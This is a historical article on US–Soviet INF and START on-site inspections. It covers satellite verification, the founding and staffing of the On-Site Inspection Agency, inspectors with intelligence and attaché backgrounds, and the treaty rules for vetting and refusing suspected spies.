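# Intelligence personnel and accepted information gathering in US–Soviet arms control inspections

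## The INF and START inspections and who ran them

In arms control, an on-site inspection is a visit by foreign inspectors to check that a facility's owner is complying with a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's nuclear missile sites on 1 July 1988. Each country sent its own inspectors, most of them military officers, without an international organisation as an intermediary.

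Two treaties gave these teams access. The first was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987. It banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and gave both countries three years to destroy the ones they had. According to the history in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, they destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Each side removed the warheads before destroying the missiles and could reuse them elsewhere.

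The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, cut long-range weapons without abolishing them. Each side could keep 1,600 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, carrying 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. START came into force only in December 1994, three years after the Soviet Union dissolved, and its inspections used much of the practice that the INF teams had worked out.

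### Spying from a distance becomes legitimate

Earlier nuclear treaties between the two countries relied on "national technical means", which are satellites and other intelligence systems that a state uses from outside the other's territory to check compliance. Dwayne Day calls the term a euphemism in The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*. The American satellites were spy satellites, which had been returning film of Soviet territory since August 1960. By 1968 analysts trusted the pictures enough to write that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year.

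That confidence made the agreements of May 1972 possible. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and the Interim Agreement from the same Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Article XII of the ABM Treaty requires each Party to use its national technical means, and forbids it to interfere with the other's or use deliberate concealment to defeat them (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972). The Interim Agreement, reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), repeats the rule almost word for word, and neither agreement let anyone onto the other side's territory.

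It was odd for two rivals to agree not to interfere with each other's spy satellites or hide treaty-limited weapons from them. Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent. In practice, the two sides had tolerated each other's satellites before they agreed to do so in writing. Richelson (2007) recounts in *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* that Moscow's loud protests against American "space espionage" faded once it had reconnaissance satellites of its own.

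National technical means were permitted only if used in a manner consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law". This allowed satellites in orbit but not aircraft in another country's airspace, such as the American U-2 that Soviet forces shot down in May 1960. The United States did not publicly admit to having photoreconnaissance satellites until October 1978, six years after signing a treaty that depended on them.

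In May 1969 the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, suggested an open satellite system used only to verify treaties, so that the secret satellites could stay secret, but the government turned this down. Day's account shows that the need to verify treaties then became a strong argument for keeping the secret programmes, and helped save the HEXAGON satellite from cancellation. The government had therefore chosen the existing intelligence services over a dedicated verification service almost twenty years before the first inspector landed in Moscow.

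### What satellites could not do

SALT had limited things that satellites could count, mainly missile silos and submarine launch tubes. According to a declassified paper from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, limits on numbers are easier to verify than limits on a weapon's quality or technical characteristics.

The INF Treaty was harder to verify. Its main target, the Soviet SS-20, was mobile, and crews could conceal it and redeploy it quickly. The ban also covered missiles in storage, which satellites could not count through a warehouse roof. These were about half of the Soviet total, according to figures that Richter takes from the two sides' data exchange in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. The Soviet Union was also still building the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked from outside like a stage of the SS-20. Satellite photographs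 could not distinguish the two missiles when they were inside their launch canisters. START later posed a similar problem because it limited warheads, and satellites could not show how many were under a missile's nose cone.

Under the INF Treaty, inspections supplemented satellite monitoring. Article XII repeated the 1972 rules on interference and concealment. It also allowed either side, for up to three years, to ask the other up to six times a year to open the roofs of the launcher shelters at a base for long-range mobile missiles and display the missiles. The host had six hours to comply.

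Halsted, a former spokesman for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* that the inspections were oversold. The Senate was then opening its hearings, in early 1988. He argued that satellites and eavesdropping would supply the grounds for any suspicion, and that if inspectors then found nothing, US officials might conclude that the Soviets had moved the evidence. He cited Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the ABM Treaty and had preferred technical means for it because inspections could produce ambiguous results. This is a reasonable objection to inspections meant to investigate a suspected violation. But most INF inspections checked a declared list of equipment at declared sites, where an inspector with a tape measure could settle questions that a satellite left open. The treaty gave no general right to visit undeclared places, so Halsted was correct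 that the United States would still depend on its intelligence services for those.

### Why Moscow had refused, and why it stopped

American negotiators had been proposing on-site inspection for more than thirty years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, a New Agency*, a chapter from the official history of the American inspection agency. Soviet leaders had generally answered that inspection was disguised espionage. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", a plan for each country to photograph the other from the air, and Nikita Khrushchev dismissed even that as a spying scheme. In 1963 a full ban on nuclear tests failed partly because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year.

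The objection was self-serving, but it had some merit. Anyone could learn a great deal about American forces from congressional hearings and the trade press. The Soviet Union concealed its forces with closed districts and censorship, so Washington would have learned more than Moscow from an exchange of inspectors on equal terms. Soviet secrecy also hid weakness. An inspector who went to a base to count launchers would inevitably see other parts of the base too.

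Under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union came to accept on-site inspection in stages. In September 1986 it signed the Stockholm Document, an agreement among 35 states that let four-person teams of officers inspect large military exercises, with no right of refusal. The signatories carried out only five such inspections in 1987. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet side accepted in principle intrusive on-site verification of missiles. By July 1987 it had also agreed in principle to exchange data, to let inspectors watch missiles being destroyed, and to open its missile inventories and facilities to them.

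The Soviet Union probably accepted inspections partly because Gorbachev wanted the American Pershing II missiles, which could reach Soviet targets within minutes, out of West Germany, and the United States had insisted from the start of the INF talks that any agreement be effectively verifiable. The inspection rights were also reciprocal, so Soviet officers would inspect American bases in Britain, Italy and Utah.

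### The inspections

The INF Treaty created five types of inspection. The counts below run to June 1994 and come from the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994).

| Type | What the inspectors did | By US teams | By Soviet and successor-state teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Checked the opening inventory against the data each side had declared | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | Watched the destruction of missiles and launchers | 137 | 109 |
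| Close-out | Confirmed that a site had ended all work with banned missiles | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice, or quota | Visited a declared or formerly declared site, which they named only after arriving in the country | 105 | 105 |
| Continuous portal monitoring | Watched the gates of a missile plant around the clock | At Votkinsk, Russia | At Magna, Utah |

The INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then ten a year until 2001. By June 1994, each side had used all 105 of the inspections it had been allowed up to then, which suggests that both still found them worthwhile long after the last banned missile was gone.

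The busiest period was the first, from 1 July to 29 August 1988, when the two sides had to check the whole declared inventory. According to the official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while Soviet teams carried out 31 in the United States and Western Europe. The American number was higher mainly because the Soviet Union had spread its missiles over about four times as many sites. Of the 129 sites, 79 were operating bases, and the rest included depots, repair shops and training schools. Inspectors from the two sides recorded a total of 7,681 treaty-limited items.

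Other counts differ slightly. The agency's later tally, in the table, has 117 American and 34 Soviet inspections. Richter gives the American figure as 129 in one passage and 114 in another; the higher number seems to be a count of sites. By any of these counts, officers of each country went through nearly all of the other's intermediate-range missile installations in two months. Richter reports that the results generally confirmed the declared data.

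### Two agencies, both under defence ministries

The United States had nobody to do this work when the treaty was signed. On 15 January 1988 Reagan directed the Secretary of Defense to create an On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA), and eleven days later the Deputy Secretary, William Taft, established it. Early estimates were that it would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. Its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, a former attaché in Moscow, took over on 1 February. About forty officers and sergeants and a few civilians joined him a week later in temporary offices in Washington, with five months to prepare for inspections.

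OSIA was a separate agency within the Defense Department and was not an intelligence agency. Its director reported to the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, the official in charge of buying weapons. An executive committee made up of that Under Secretary, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff oversaw OSIA and passed down guidance from an interagency process that the President had set up. OSIA's charter, whose terms the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, made it responsible for managing American inspections abroad and everything connected with Soviet inspections of American sites. Its duties did not include intelligence collection, and no intelligence agency was in the chain of command above the director.

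The agency also had ties to the intelligence world. Other departments filled its senior posts. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency supplied the principal deputy director, and the State Department supplied the deputy for international negotiations. The Director of the FBI chose the third deputy, who handled counterintelligence, the work of detecting and blocking another state's spying. This post suggests that the agency expected Soviet inspectors to do more than count missiles.

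On the Soviet side, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC), part of the Ministry of Defence in Moscow, handled inspections and escorts under Major General Vladimir Medvedev, who had served on the General Staff and helped prepare the treaty documents in Geneva. The exception was Votkinsk, where the Ministry of Defence Industries oversaw the arrangements for the American monitors. Both capitals had opened centres of this name under an agreement of September 1987 to exchange urgent messages about nuclear matters. The American centre, in the State Department, continued to handle only messages.

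Both governments therefore gave the job to their military establishments. This was practical because the sites were working missile bases and few people outside the armed forces could tell one missile stage from another. It also meant that every inspector worked for the government that would decide whether the other side had cheated. Richter explains that inspection teams could record facts and note ambiguities, but that governments judged compliance.

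### Accepted collection

Neither treaty authorized espionage. Article XI of the INF Treaty allows inspections only to verify compliance, and Article XII protects national technical means but not agents on the ground. An inspector who recruited an informant or smuggled in a hidden sensor would still have been spying.

Without resorting to that sort of conduct, an alert officer would still pick up a good deal beyond the permitted count of missiles, such as the condition of a base or the way its crews worked. Richter writes that the teams in 1988 gained "significant additional knowledge about each other's forces, operations and doctrines", and he mentions this alongside the friendly relations between inspectors and escorts, as part of a success. This can be called accepted collection, meaning information gathering by inspectors that stays within the treaty's rules and that the host expects and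 does not treat as a breach. Neither treaty uses the phrase. Hosts tolerated this collection but did not have to allow it. They could lawfully prevent inspectors from seeing anything but the missiles, whereas blinding a satellite was a treaty violation under the 1972 rule.

### What remains of the treaties

A State Department spokesman told the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that after the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine shared its inspection rights under both treaties. INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, although the ban had no end date. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, citing Russian noncompliance, and the treaty lapsed six months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

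START expired in December 2009 after its full fifteen years. Its successor, New START, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and also provided for inspections. Those stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in them. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Washington had not formally answered a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's limits for a year. Donald Trump called for a new treaty instead. Russia's foreign minister said that Moscow would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did.

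Most recently, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contains no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As of December 2026, no treaty limits American and Russian strategic weapons, and neither country has a treaty right to send inspectors to the other's nuclear missile bases.

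## Choosing inspectors with military and intelligence experience

When the On-Site Inspection Agency opened in February 1988, nobody in the United States had inspected a Soviet missile base. According to *A New Era in Arms Control*, an agency brochure from the mid-1990s, director Roland Lajoie could not recruit experienced treaty inspectors because there were none. He looked instead for people with direct experience of the Soviet armed forces, for officers who had worked with the missiles that the treaty banned, and for Russian linguists.

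### Who knew the Soviet army

Few Americans had direct experience of the Soviet armed forces, and most of those who did had observed them as part of their jobs. Scott Ritter, a Marine intelligence officer who joined OSIA as a first lieutenant in early 1988, describes the available experts in his Truthdig essay *Arms Control, With a Heart*, written for the treaty's thirtieth anniversary. They had served on submarines and reconnaissance aircraft, at listening stations, in embassies in Moscow and elsewhere in the Soviet bloc, or in the US Military Liaison Mission, which observed Soviet forces in East Germany. Many of the embassy officers were military attachés, who are posted with the host government's knowledge and whose work includes reporting on its armed forces.

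OSIA's own history, *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997), supports Ritter on this. The first Army officers to arrive came from Pershing II missile battalions, attaché posts in the Soviet Union or the Liaison Mission. The Air Force officers had served in cruise missile wings or as attachés. The Navy and Marine Corps sent attachés, line officers and language specialists. A few people had helped finish the treaty in Geneva or had sat on the ten-man task force that planned the agency for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Many of the enlisted members were Russian linguists, who would translate on inspections and for Soviet visitors. Former attachés and Liaison Mission officers were clearly prominent among the first forty or so arrivals, but they may not have been a majority, since Willford does not give a number for each background.

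By mid-March the agency had identified 200 people, according to *Setting Up An Agency*, another chapter of the official history that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts. They included the chiefs of 20 inspection teams, 50 escorts for three field offices, two teams to watch missiles being destroyed, and part of the staff for the factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna.

The armed services had few Russian speakers to spare. A Navy commander, Marjory Stevens, had the job of persuading them to release Russia experts, linguists and missile specialists. According to Ritter, the Defense Department asked the Marine Corps for a major fluent in Russian. The officer in charge of assignments could not find a suitable major or captain, so he sent Ritter, a lieutenant who had studied Russian at college.

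The shortage continued after the first inspections. In November 1989, the U.S. Congress found in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1990 and 1991* (1989) that the INF Treaty alone was placing "severe stress" on the supply of qualified people. It noted an estimate that a START agreement might open about 2,500 Soviet locations to inspection, compared with 120 under INF. The act ordered OSIA to build a database of people, inside and outside government, with technical or language skills suited to inspections. With so few candidates, a rule against intelligence backgrounds would probably have left OSIA unable to fill its teams in 1988.

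### The Military Liaison Mission

Lajoie had such a background himself. He served two tours in Vietnam as an intelligence officer and studied Russian from 1967 to 1970, according to his obituary in the Sun Journal. In 1973 he went to Moscow for three years as an assistant Army attaché, and he returned as Army attaché from 1981 to 1983. During those postings he watched SS-20 missiles paraded through Red Square. He then led the Liaison Mission until 1986 and was the defence attaché in Paris when the Reagan administration chose him to set up OSIA.

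The Liaison Mission was a team of 14 men, based in West Berlin and Potsdam and authorized by a Cold War accord to observe Soviet forces in East Germany. The Soviet army had a matching unit in West Germany, and Britain and France ran similar teams in East Germany. Every day the Americans drove across the Glienicke Bridge and spread out through East Germany, looking especially for the short-range ballistic missiles that Moscow had begun to station in Eastern Europe. The obituary describes this work as "mutually accepted espionage". Ritter writes that spying was the mission's real but unstated job.

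The two armies argued about the rules of observation, but both accepted the practice. In March 1985 a Soviet sentry shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, one of Lajoie's officers, who had gone unarmed to look at a tank storage building. The senior Soviet general in East Germany, Grigori Krivosheyev, told Lajoie that Nicholson had ignored a warning, and protested what he called a serious violation of the rules. Nicholson's driver later testified that there had been no warning. Even then, Krivosheyev objected only to Nicholson's behavior and did not dispute the mission's right to observe Soviet forces.

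Five days after the shooting, Lajoie repeatedly asked Krivosheyev whether he felt any remorse. The general said no, and Lajoie and a Marine officer, Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley, walked out of the meeting. Four months later a Soviet army truck rammed Lajoie's vehicle and broke bones around his eye. According to his son-in-law, Lajoie was convinced the ramming was retaliation for the walkout.

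Service in the Liaison Mission was good preparation for inspections. Its officers learned to recognise Soviet equipment, work unarmed near Soviet soldiers, and argue about the limits of an agreement with the people they were watching. But their patrols had looked for things the Soviet army wanted to hide, while an inspector would go where his escorts took him and check what the host had declared. A former mission officer who behaved at a missile base as he had on patrol could have caused a serious incident.

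### How Lajoie chose the team chiefs

Lajoie interviewed and picked each of the first 20 team chiefs himself. All were experienced officers, roughly major to colonel in rank. Most had at least 15 years of service, an advanced degree, good Russian and experience of commanding small teams. In the official history's chapter on setting up the agency, Lajoie says he expected to have no time for a full training programme or detailed guidance, so he wanted people who knew the Soviet Union, "but mostly, I wanted somebody whose judgment I could trust."

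The chiefs would need that judgement because they could not contact their headquarters directly from a Soviet base. A chief decided when an inspection began and ended, within the treaty's time limits. He handled disagreements about the treaty on the spot and signed the official report. The first inspections also set precedents for later ones, as Willford notes, so a careless concession in July 1988 could have lasted for years.

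The chiefs then helped test, interview and select their deputies, linguists and inspectors. The treaty limited most teams to ten people, but allowed 20 for a team watching missiles being destroyed and 30 for the group at a factory gate. On a team of ten, a chief who spoke Russian could give more of the places to people who knew missiles.

Kelley, who had walked out on Krivosheyev with Lajoie, led the first team to inspect a Soviet missile base. According to FAS's *First American Inspections*, the team included a deputy, linguists, missile operations specialists and Lajoie.

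Kelley also had a say in choosing other Marines. Ritter recalls that one team chief, Lieutenant Colonel Tom Brock, wanted him as an inspector, but Kelley stopped him in a hallway, questioned him in Russian about technical points in the treaty and turned him down. Ritter is the only source for this story, but it is unflattering to him, which makes it more believable. It suggests that an intelligence background was not enough to get an officer onto a team if his Russian was poor.

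Some successful inspectors had no obvious connection with intelligence. Lieutenant Tamara Suwalow McKenna of the Coast Guard served as a linguist on 34 inspections in two years. A short biography reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists mentions the Coast Guard Academy and an advanced degree, but no intelligence posting. She had worried about technical vocabulary but found less of it than she expected. Other work required mainly knowledge of missiles. Commander John Williams led a team that measured each banned Soviet missile type, and every later American team used his figures to identify what it saw.

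### Deputies from three agencies

According to the Federation of American Scientists, other agencies supplied Lajoie with three deputies. George Rueckert, from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, was a career diplomat who had helped negotiate the INF Treaty. Raymond Smith, from the State Department, had served in the Moscow embassy. Edward Curran, chosen by the FBI director, handled counterintelligence. The FBI kept this last post into the mid-1990s, when the inspection agency's brochure described the FBI director as choosing that deputy from among senior FBI officials.

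Ritter joined Curran's office after Kelley rejected him, although he admitted he knew almost nothing about counterintelligence. The office left the travelling teams alone because their visits were short and their members stayed together, which gave Soviet officers little chance to recruit anyone. It worried more about Votkinsk, because Americans would be living there.

Ritter writes that he obtained approval for random polygraph tests of everyone assigned to Votkinsk, and for three counterintelligence officers who would take turns there. Colonel Douglas Englund, one of the two officers in charge of the monitoring and a former attaché in Moscow, thought the plan was lunacy. As a compromise, Lajoie took one polygraph test himself and then quietly ended the testing. The three counterintelligence posts were kept, but the officers would work directly for Englund, who insisted on choosing them.

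Ritter had a personal interest in this story. He wrote the essay as a tribute to Englund, who had recently died. He also misdates the first inspections to 1987. But other sources confirm several details. The official history places Curran, Englund, Brock and Kelley in the jobs that Ritter gives them. FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* lists Ritter on the first Votkinsk team, along with Stuart O'Neill, an Air Force officer whom Ritter names as a colleague on the counterintelligence staff. The list does not mention that either man worked in counterintelligence.

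The two accounts differ on when Ritter arrived. In the official one, all 19 members of the team flew in on 1 July 1988. Ritter says he came in June with an advance party of five, and that 14 people followed in July. The two groups add up to 19, so the official list may have combined them. Ritter is the only source for the polygraph dispute.

### The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency

Neither the CIA nor the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, chose a deputy director of OSIA, though both had helped with planning. The research firm PSR worked closely with analysts of satellite and aerial images from both agencies for *An Assessment of the Utility of On Site Inspection for INF*, its study of how inspections might work at Soviet short-range missile sites.

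The CIA also took part in the campaign for Senate approval of the treaty. *Meeting on INF Ratification* (1987), a set of White House planning papers, lists the CIA's deputy director, Robert Gates, among the officials invited to discuss strategy. The papers include a schedule of Senate intelligence hearings, at which CIA witnesses were to cover treaty monitoring, including on-site inspection, and the FBI and the Defense Department were to report on counterintelligence. These plans do not cover who would serve on the inspection teams.

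The DIA's one clear connection with OSIA's staff was through the former attachés, who had worked for the DIA because it runs the American attaché service. That does not establish that they still worked for it while at OSIA.

The most direct claim about intelligence duties appeared in January 1988, when the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Agency to Check Treaty Compliance* reported that inspectors would be "responsible for collection of military and industrial intelligence during inspections". The article calls the new body the Defense Inspection Agency, a name it never took, so the reporter was probably working from an early plan. OSIA's charter did not include a duty to collect intelligence. The report is reasonable evidence that some officials expected inspectors to do so, but weaker evidence that OSIA ordered it. It does not mention CIA or DIA staff.

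Some of the documents that might settle the question are still secret. The CIA's file *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988) should contain testimony by the agency's deputy director on the resources needed to monitor the treaty, but the agency withheld that testimony. The released file consists of a notice for 178 missing pages, a published speech by the arms control adviser Paul Nitze, and a notice for 24 more missing pages.

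The agency's historian, Harahan, acknowledges in the preface to its official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, that the Defense Department and other agencies reviewed the manuscript before publication, and calls the review "longer and more recondite than anticipated". A book reviewed this way would be unlikely to identify any CIA officers among the inspectors. It mentions that the first staff included a few civilians from other government agencies but does not name the agencies.

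The law on OSIA also leaves unclear whether the CIA or the DIA was represented among the agency's senior officials. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* originally listed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the State Department as represented there. It omitted the CIA and the DIA, but it also omitted the FBI, which certainly filled one of the top posts.

OSIA employed former intelligence officers as inspectors and, if Ritter is right, sent serving counterintelligence officers to Votkinsk. These sources do not identify any team member as a serving CIA or DIA officer, but they do not rule out that some were.

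Lajoie left OSIA in January 1991. In 1992 General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, chose him to set up an Office of Military Affairs inside the CIA, according to the Nashua Telegraph's *Major General (ret) Roland Lajoie* (2023). The office gave military commanders better access to CIA information. This later job is not evidence that he worked for the CIA earlier.

### The Soviet inspectors

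Much less is public about the Soviet inspectors. The main description comes from General Medvedev, the head of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, in an interview with the Defence Ministry's newspaper, *Krasnaya Zvezda*. In a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, he called his people "highly skilled specialists, mainly missilemen". Most were senior officers with long service, although the translators were young, and the average age was a little over 40.

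Missile officers were a sensible choice for Moscow. The centre's staff also escorted American teams around Soviet bases, so the centre needed people who knew what was on those bases and what an American might learn from seeing it. The Soviet Union had less need of officers who had spent years secretly studying American forces, because so much about those forces was already public.

Some American officials assumed that the visitors were spies. In November 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Increase in Espionage Feared* described ten Soviet inspectors arriving in San Diego to inspect a General Dynamics plant that had once made cruise missile launch systems. An Air Force spokesman told the paper that the inspectors could, in effect, go wherever they liked in the plant. An unnamed senior official predicted that they would be ten of the KGB's best agents. He gave no names or evidence, and the remark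 reads more like a boast about FBI surveillance than an intelligence finding. A team made up only of KGB agents would also have struggled to do the inspection, which required people who knew missile equipment.

The official had some reason for suspicion. The FBI believed that the Soviet Union gave about 35 per cent of its diplomatic posts to intelligence officers. In 1986 the United States had expelled 13 diplomats from the Soviet consulate in San Francisco, and James Geer, head of the FBI's intelligence division, thought that Moscow might use visiting delegations to make up for the loss. At the diplomatic rate, a team of ten inspectors would have included three or four intelligence officers, but nobody in the article gives a reason to think that the rate applied to inspectors.

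Officers of the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, would have been easier to include than KGB agents. The GRU belonged to the General Staff, where Medvedev had served, and his centre was part of the same ministry. Medvedev's description does not rule out GRU involvement, because a missile specialist could also have been reporting to the GRU. Ritter worked with the FBI in Salt Lake City on matters concerning the Soviet monitors at Magna, but he does not identify any of them as an intelligence officer in his essay. Some Soviet inspectors probably had intelligence duties, given how both services worked, but the available evidence does not identify any of them.

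### Expertise and suspicion

Lajoie's choices made sense in the spring of 1988 because his teams would be working alone, with new procedures, in a country that had spent decades calling inspection espionage. "We know the treaty, the environment and the resistances," he told reporters that May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit*. Someone who had lived in Moscow was more likely to be able to tell a deliberate delay from ordinary Soviet bureaucracy. The agency could not teach this kind of knowledge in a few weeks. Ritter and O'Neill took a ten-day refresher course in Russian before they left for Votkinsk, and Ritter writes that neither made meaningful progress.

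The obvious drawback was that the Soviet side had good reason to distrust these people. Lajoie and Kelley had insulted a senior Soviet general only three years earlier. Ritter reports that several others who served in the Liaison Mission when Nicholson died also joined OSIA. They might have carried a grudge into the inspections, and their hosts might have assumed they had come to continue their old work. Each government could object to individuals on the other's list of inspectors, but a Soviet ban on everyone with this background would have removed some of the best-qualified Americans.

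The inspectors' careers do not seem to have done much harm. McKenna, who entered the Soviet Union with the third American team, had expected stiff formality, but she recalled that the Soviet officers went out of their way to show that they were complying. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Medvedev's deputy, Colonel Shabalin, told the Soviet news agency TASS in August 1988 that the inspections had produced good working relations. Both governments wanted the treaty to look like a success that summer, so these remarks may be a little too positive, but the two sides completed the opening inspections on time. Lajoie's past may even have helped, since the Soviet army had officers doing the same work in West Germany and would have understood it.

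Another concern is that former intelligence officers might put intelligence agencies' interests ahead of the treaty. Ritter gives two counterexamples. Englund opposed his own government's counterintelligence plan for Votkinsk because he thought it would damage the work. He and Brock later resisted CIA pressure while helping United Nations inspectors in Iraq. Ritter admired both men and is not a neutral witness, but his account suggests that it is risky to infer an inspector's loyalties from his earlier jobs.

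The argument for relying on such people became weaker with time. OSIA had less than five months to prepare for the first INF inspections, but more than three years passed between the signing of START and its entry into force. OSIA reports that it recruited, trained and certified 12 START teams and held more than 170 mock inspections during that period. Its staff also grew from 241 at the end of 1990 to more than 600 during 1992, largely because of a separate treaty on conventional forces in Europe, according to Willford. By then the agency could have taught missile officers much of what its first team chiefs had learned as attachés or in the Liaison Mission. Neither publication gives the backgrounds of the START inspectors, so it is unclear whether OSIA did so.

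## Exchanging lists of names and objecting to suspected spies

Before sending an inspector, each country had to give the other the inspector's name and wait for an answer. This gave the host a chance to keep out people it believed to be spies. Under START, however, the host could freely refuse only resident monitors and aircrew. It could not refuse a short-notice inspector on suspicion alone.

### From a name to a visa

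The INF Treaty came into force on 1 June 1988 and required each side to hand over three lists within a day. The first named the inspectors who would visit sites for a limited time, including the short-notice inspectors. The second named the resident monitors for the factory gates at Votkinsk or Magna, and the third named aircrew. No list could hold more than 200 people at once. Inspectors had to be citizens of the country that sent them, so the United States could not use missile experts from allied countries.

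The host had 20 days to answer. It then had to issue visas, valid for at least two years, within 30 days of receiving the names. In the first round, a country that delivered its lists on the last permitted day, 2 June, could not insist on visas until 2 July, a day after inspections began.

START kept this procedure, but its *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* raised the ceilings to 400 inspectors and 300 monitors and set no limit on aircrew. The two sides agreed separately on 31 July 1991 to exchange their first lists before the treaty came into force. The 20 days for an answer began only when the treaty took effect, so reviewers had longer to study the first names than later ones.

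A START list gave each candidate's full name, date and place of birth, and passport number if available. The rules did not require a rank, an employer or a career history, so a host that wanted to know whether a candidate worked for an intelligence service had to find out for itself.

In the United States, the FBI did the background checks on the people listed. The US government's commentary on the rules, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, explains that the negotiators wanted limits on the number of names that were high enough to provide enough people but low enough to keep the checks manageable. Aircrew lists had no fixed limit because the US Military Airlift Command changed its personnel too often for one to be practical.

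The FBI's workload also affected how often a country could change its lists. The INF Treaty set no limit, but START allowed only one set of changes every 21 days, with at most 30 new inspectors, 25 new monitors and 25 new aircrew each time. According to the START analysis, the limits reduced the FBI's work in checking Soviet candidates and the paperwork needed to keep the lists current. Because answers were due within 20 days, the bureau would normally have finished one batch before the next arrived. A country adding 30 inspectors at a time would have needed about nine months to replace all 400, so it could not send the reviewers hundreds of unfamiliar names shortly before an inspection.

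After accepting an inspector, the host still did not know when he would come. Kelley's team, the first to inspect a Soviet missile base, followed the INF notice procedure in July 1988. According to FAS, the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center sent the names of the team and its aircrew to its Soviet counterpart 16 hours before the team was due in Moscow. START kept 16 hours as the minimum for short-notice inspections and required seven days' notice for replacement monitors. A host could use the 16 hours to check its files and choose escorts, but it could not refuse someone it had already accepted unless it had one of the treaty's grounds for removing him.

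### Who could be refused

START gave the host very different powers over the two main lists. It could refuse a proposed inspector only if he was under indictment for a crime on its territory, had a criminal conviction, or was someone it had previously expelled. It could refuse a proposed monitor simply because it found him unacceptable, and the same went for aircrew. (The wording leaves unclear whether an inspector's conviction had to come from the host's own courts.)

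The host country could not refuse an inspector just for working for an intelligence service. It could refuse anyone it had previously expelled, which excluded some known spies because governments that expelled Soviet officials usually did so for espionage. But this rule did not keep out intelligence officers with a clean record in that country.

The START analysis attributes the difference to "lesser counter-intelligence concerns" about inspectors, who would spend less time in the country than monitors and face tighter travel restrictions. The On-Site Inspection Agency's counterintelligence staff had made a similar judgement in 1988 about Americans travelling to the Soviet Union. Ritter writes in his Truthdig essay that the FBI was responsible for counterintelligence operations involving Soviet inspectors in the United States.

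This reasoning is convincing for clandestine work. An inspector under escort for his whole visit has little opportunity to meet an informant or cultivate a new one, while a monitor who lives near a missile plant for weeks has more. The reasoning is less convincing for observation, because a trained intelligence officer could learn a good deal from one day on a missile base. START addressed that risk with rules on what inspectors could see, carry and record, and did not try to exclude the most skilled observers.

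The narrow grounds for refusing inspectors probably also served to stop a host from rejecting the other side's best linguists and missile specialists, which would have weakened the inspections without openly blocking them. The analysis does not mention this purpose. START left the same risk in place for monitors, whom a host could reject without explanation. A host that rejected every proposed monitor would presumably have violated its general duty to facilitate monitoring, but one that rejected only the most capable candidates would have been much harder to challenge.

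The host did not have to explain why it refused a newly proposed name, and its reply only had to record agreement or objection for each person. An inspector's own government would normally know whether the inspector had ever been expelled or charged, so it could often tell whether an objection was valid.

Once the host had accepted someone, even a monitor, it needed a specific reason to demand his removal. It had to determine that he was under indictment in the host country, had been convicted or expelled, or had broken the rules governing inspections or monitoring, and this time it had to state the reason. The inspecting Party then had to delete him from its list and, if he was in the country, recall him promptly.

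### The looser wording of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty had already treated resident monitors and other inspectors differently, but less clearly. Section III, paragraph 3 of its inspection protocol let a host reject a resident monitor as "unacceptable" within 20 days. If the host did not object in that time, the monitor stayed on the list. For all other inspectors, the same paragraph required the host to inform the other side of "its agreement to the designation" of each person. It did not mention objections to these inspectors or list any grounds for them.

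This could mean that the host had to accept everyone, or that nobody could serve without its consent. The second reading seems more likely, because the paragraph on visas guaranteed visas only to people to whom the host "has agreed". If so, an INF host could have refused a short-notice inspector for any reason, which START no longer allowed.

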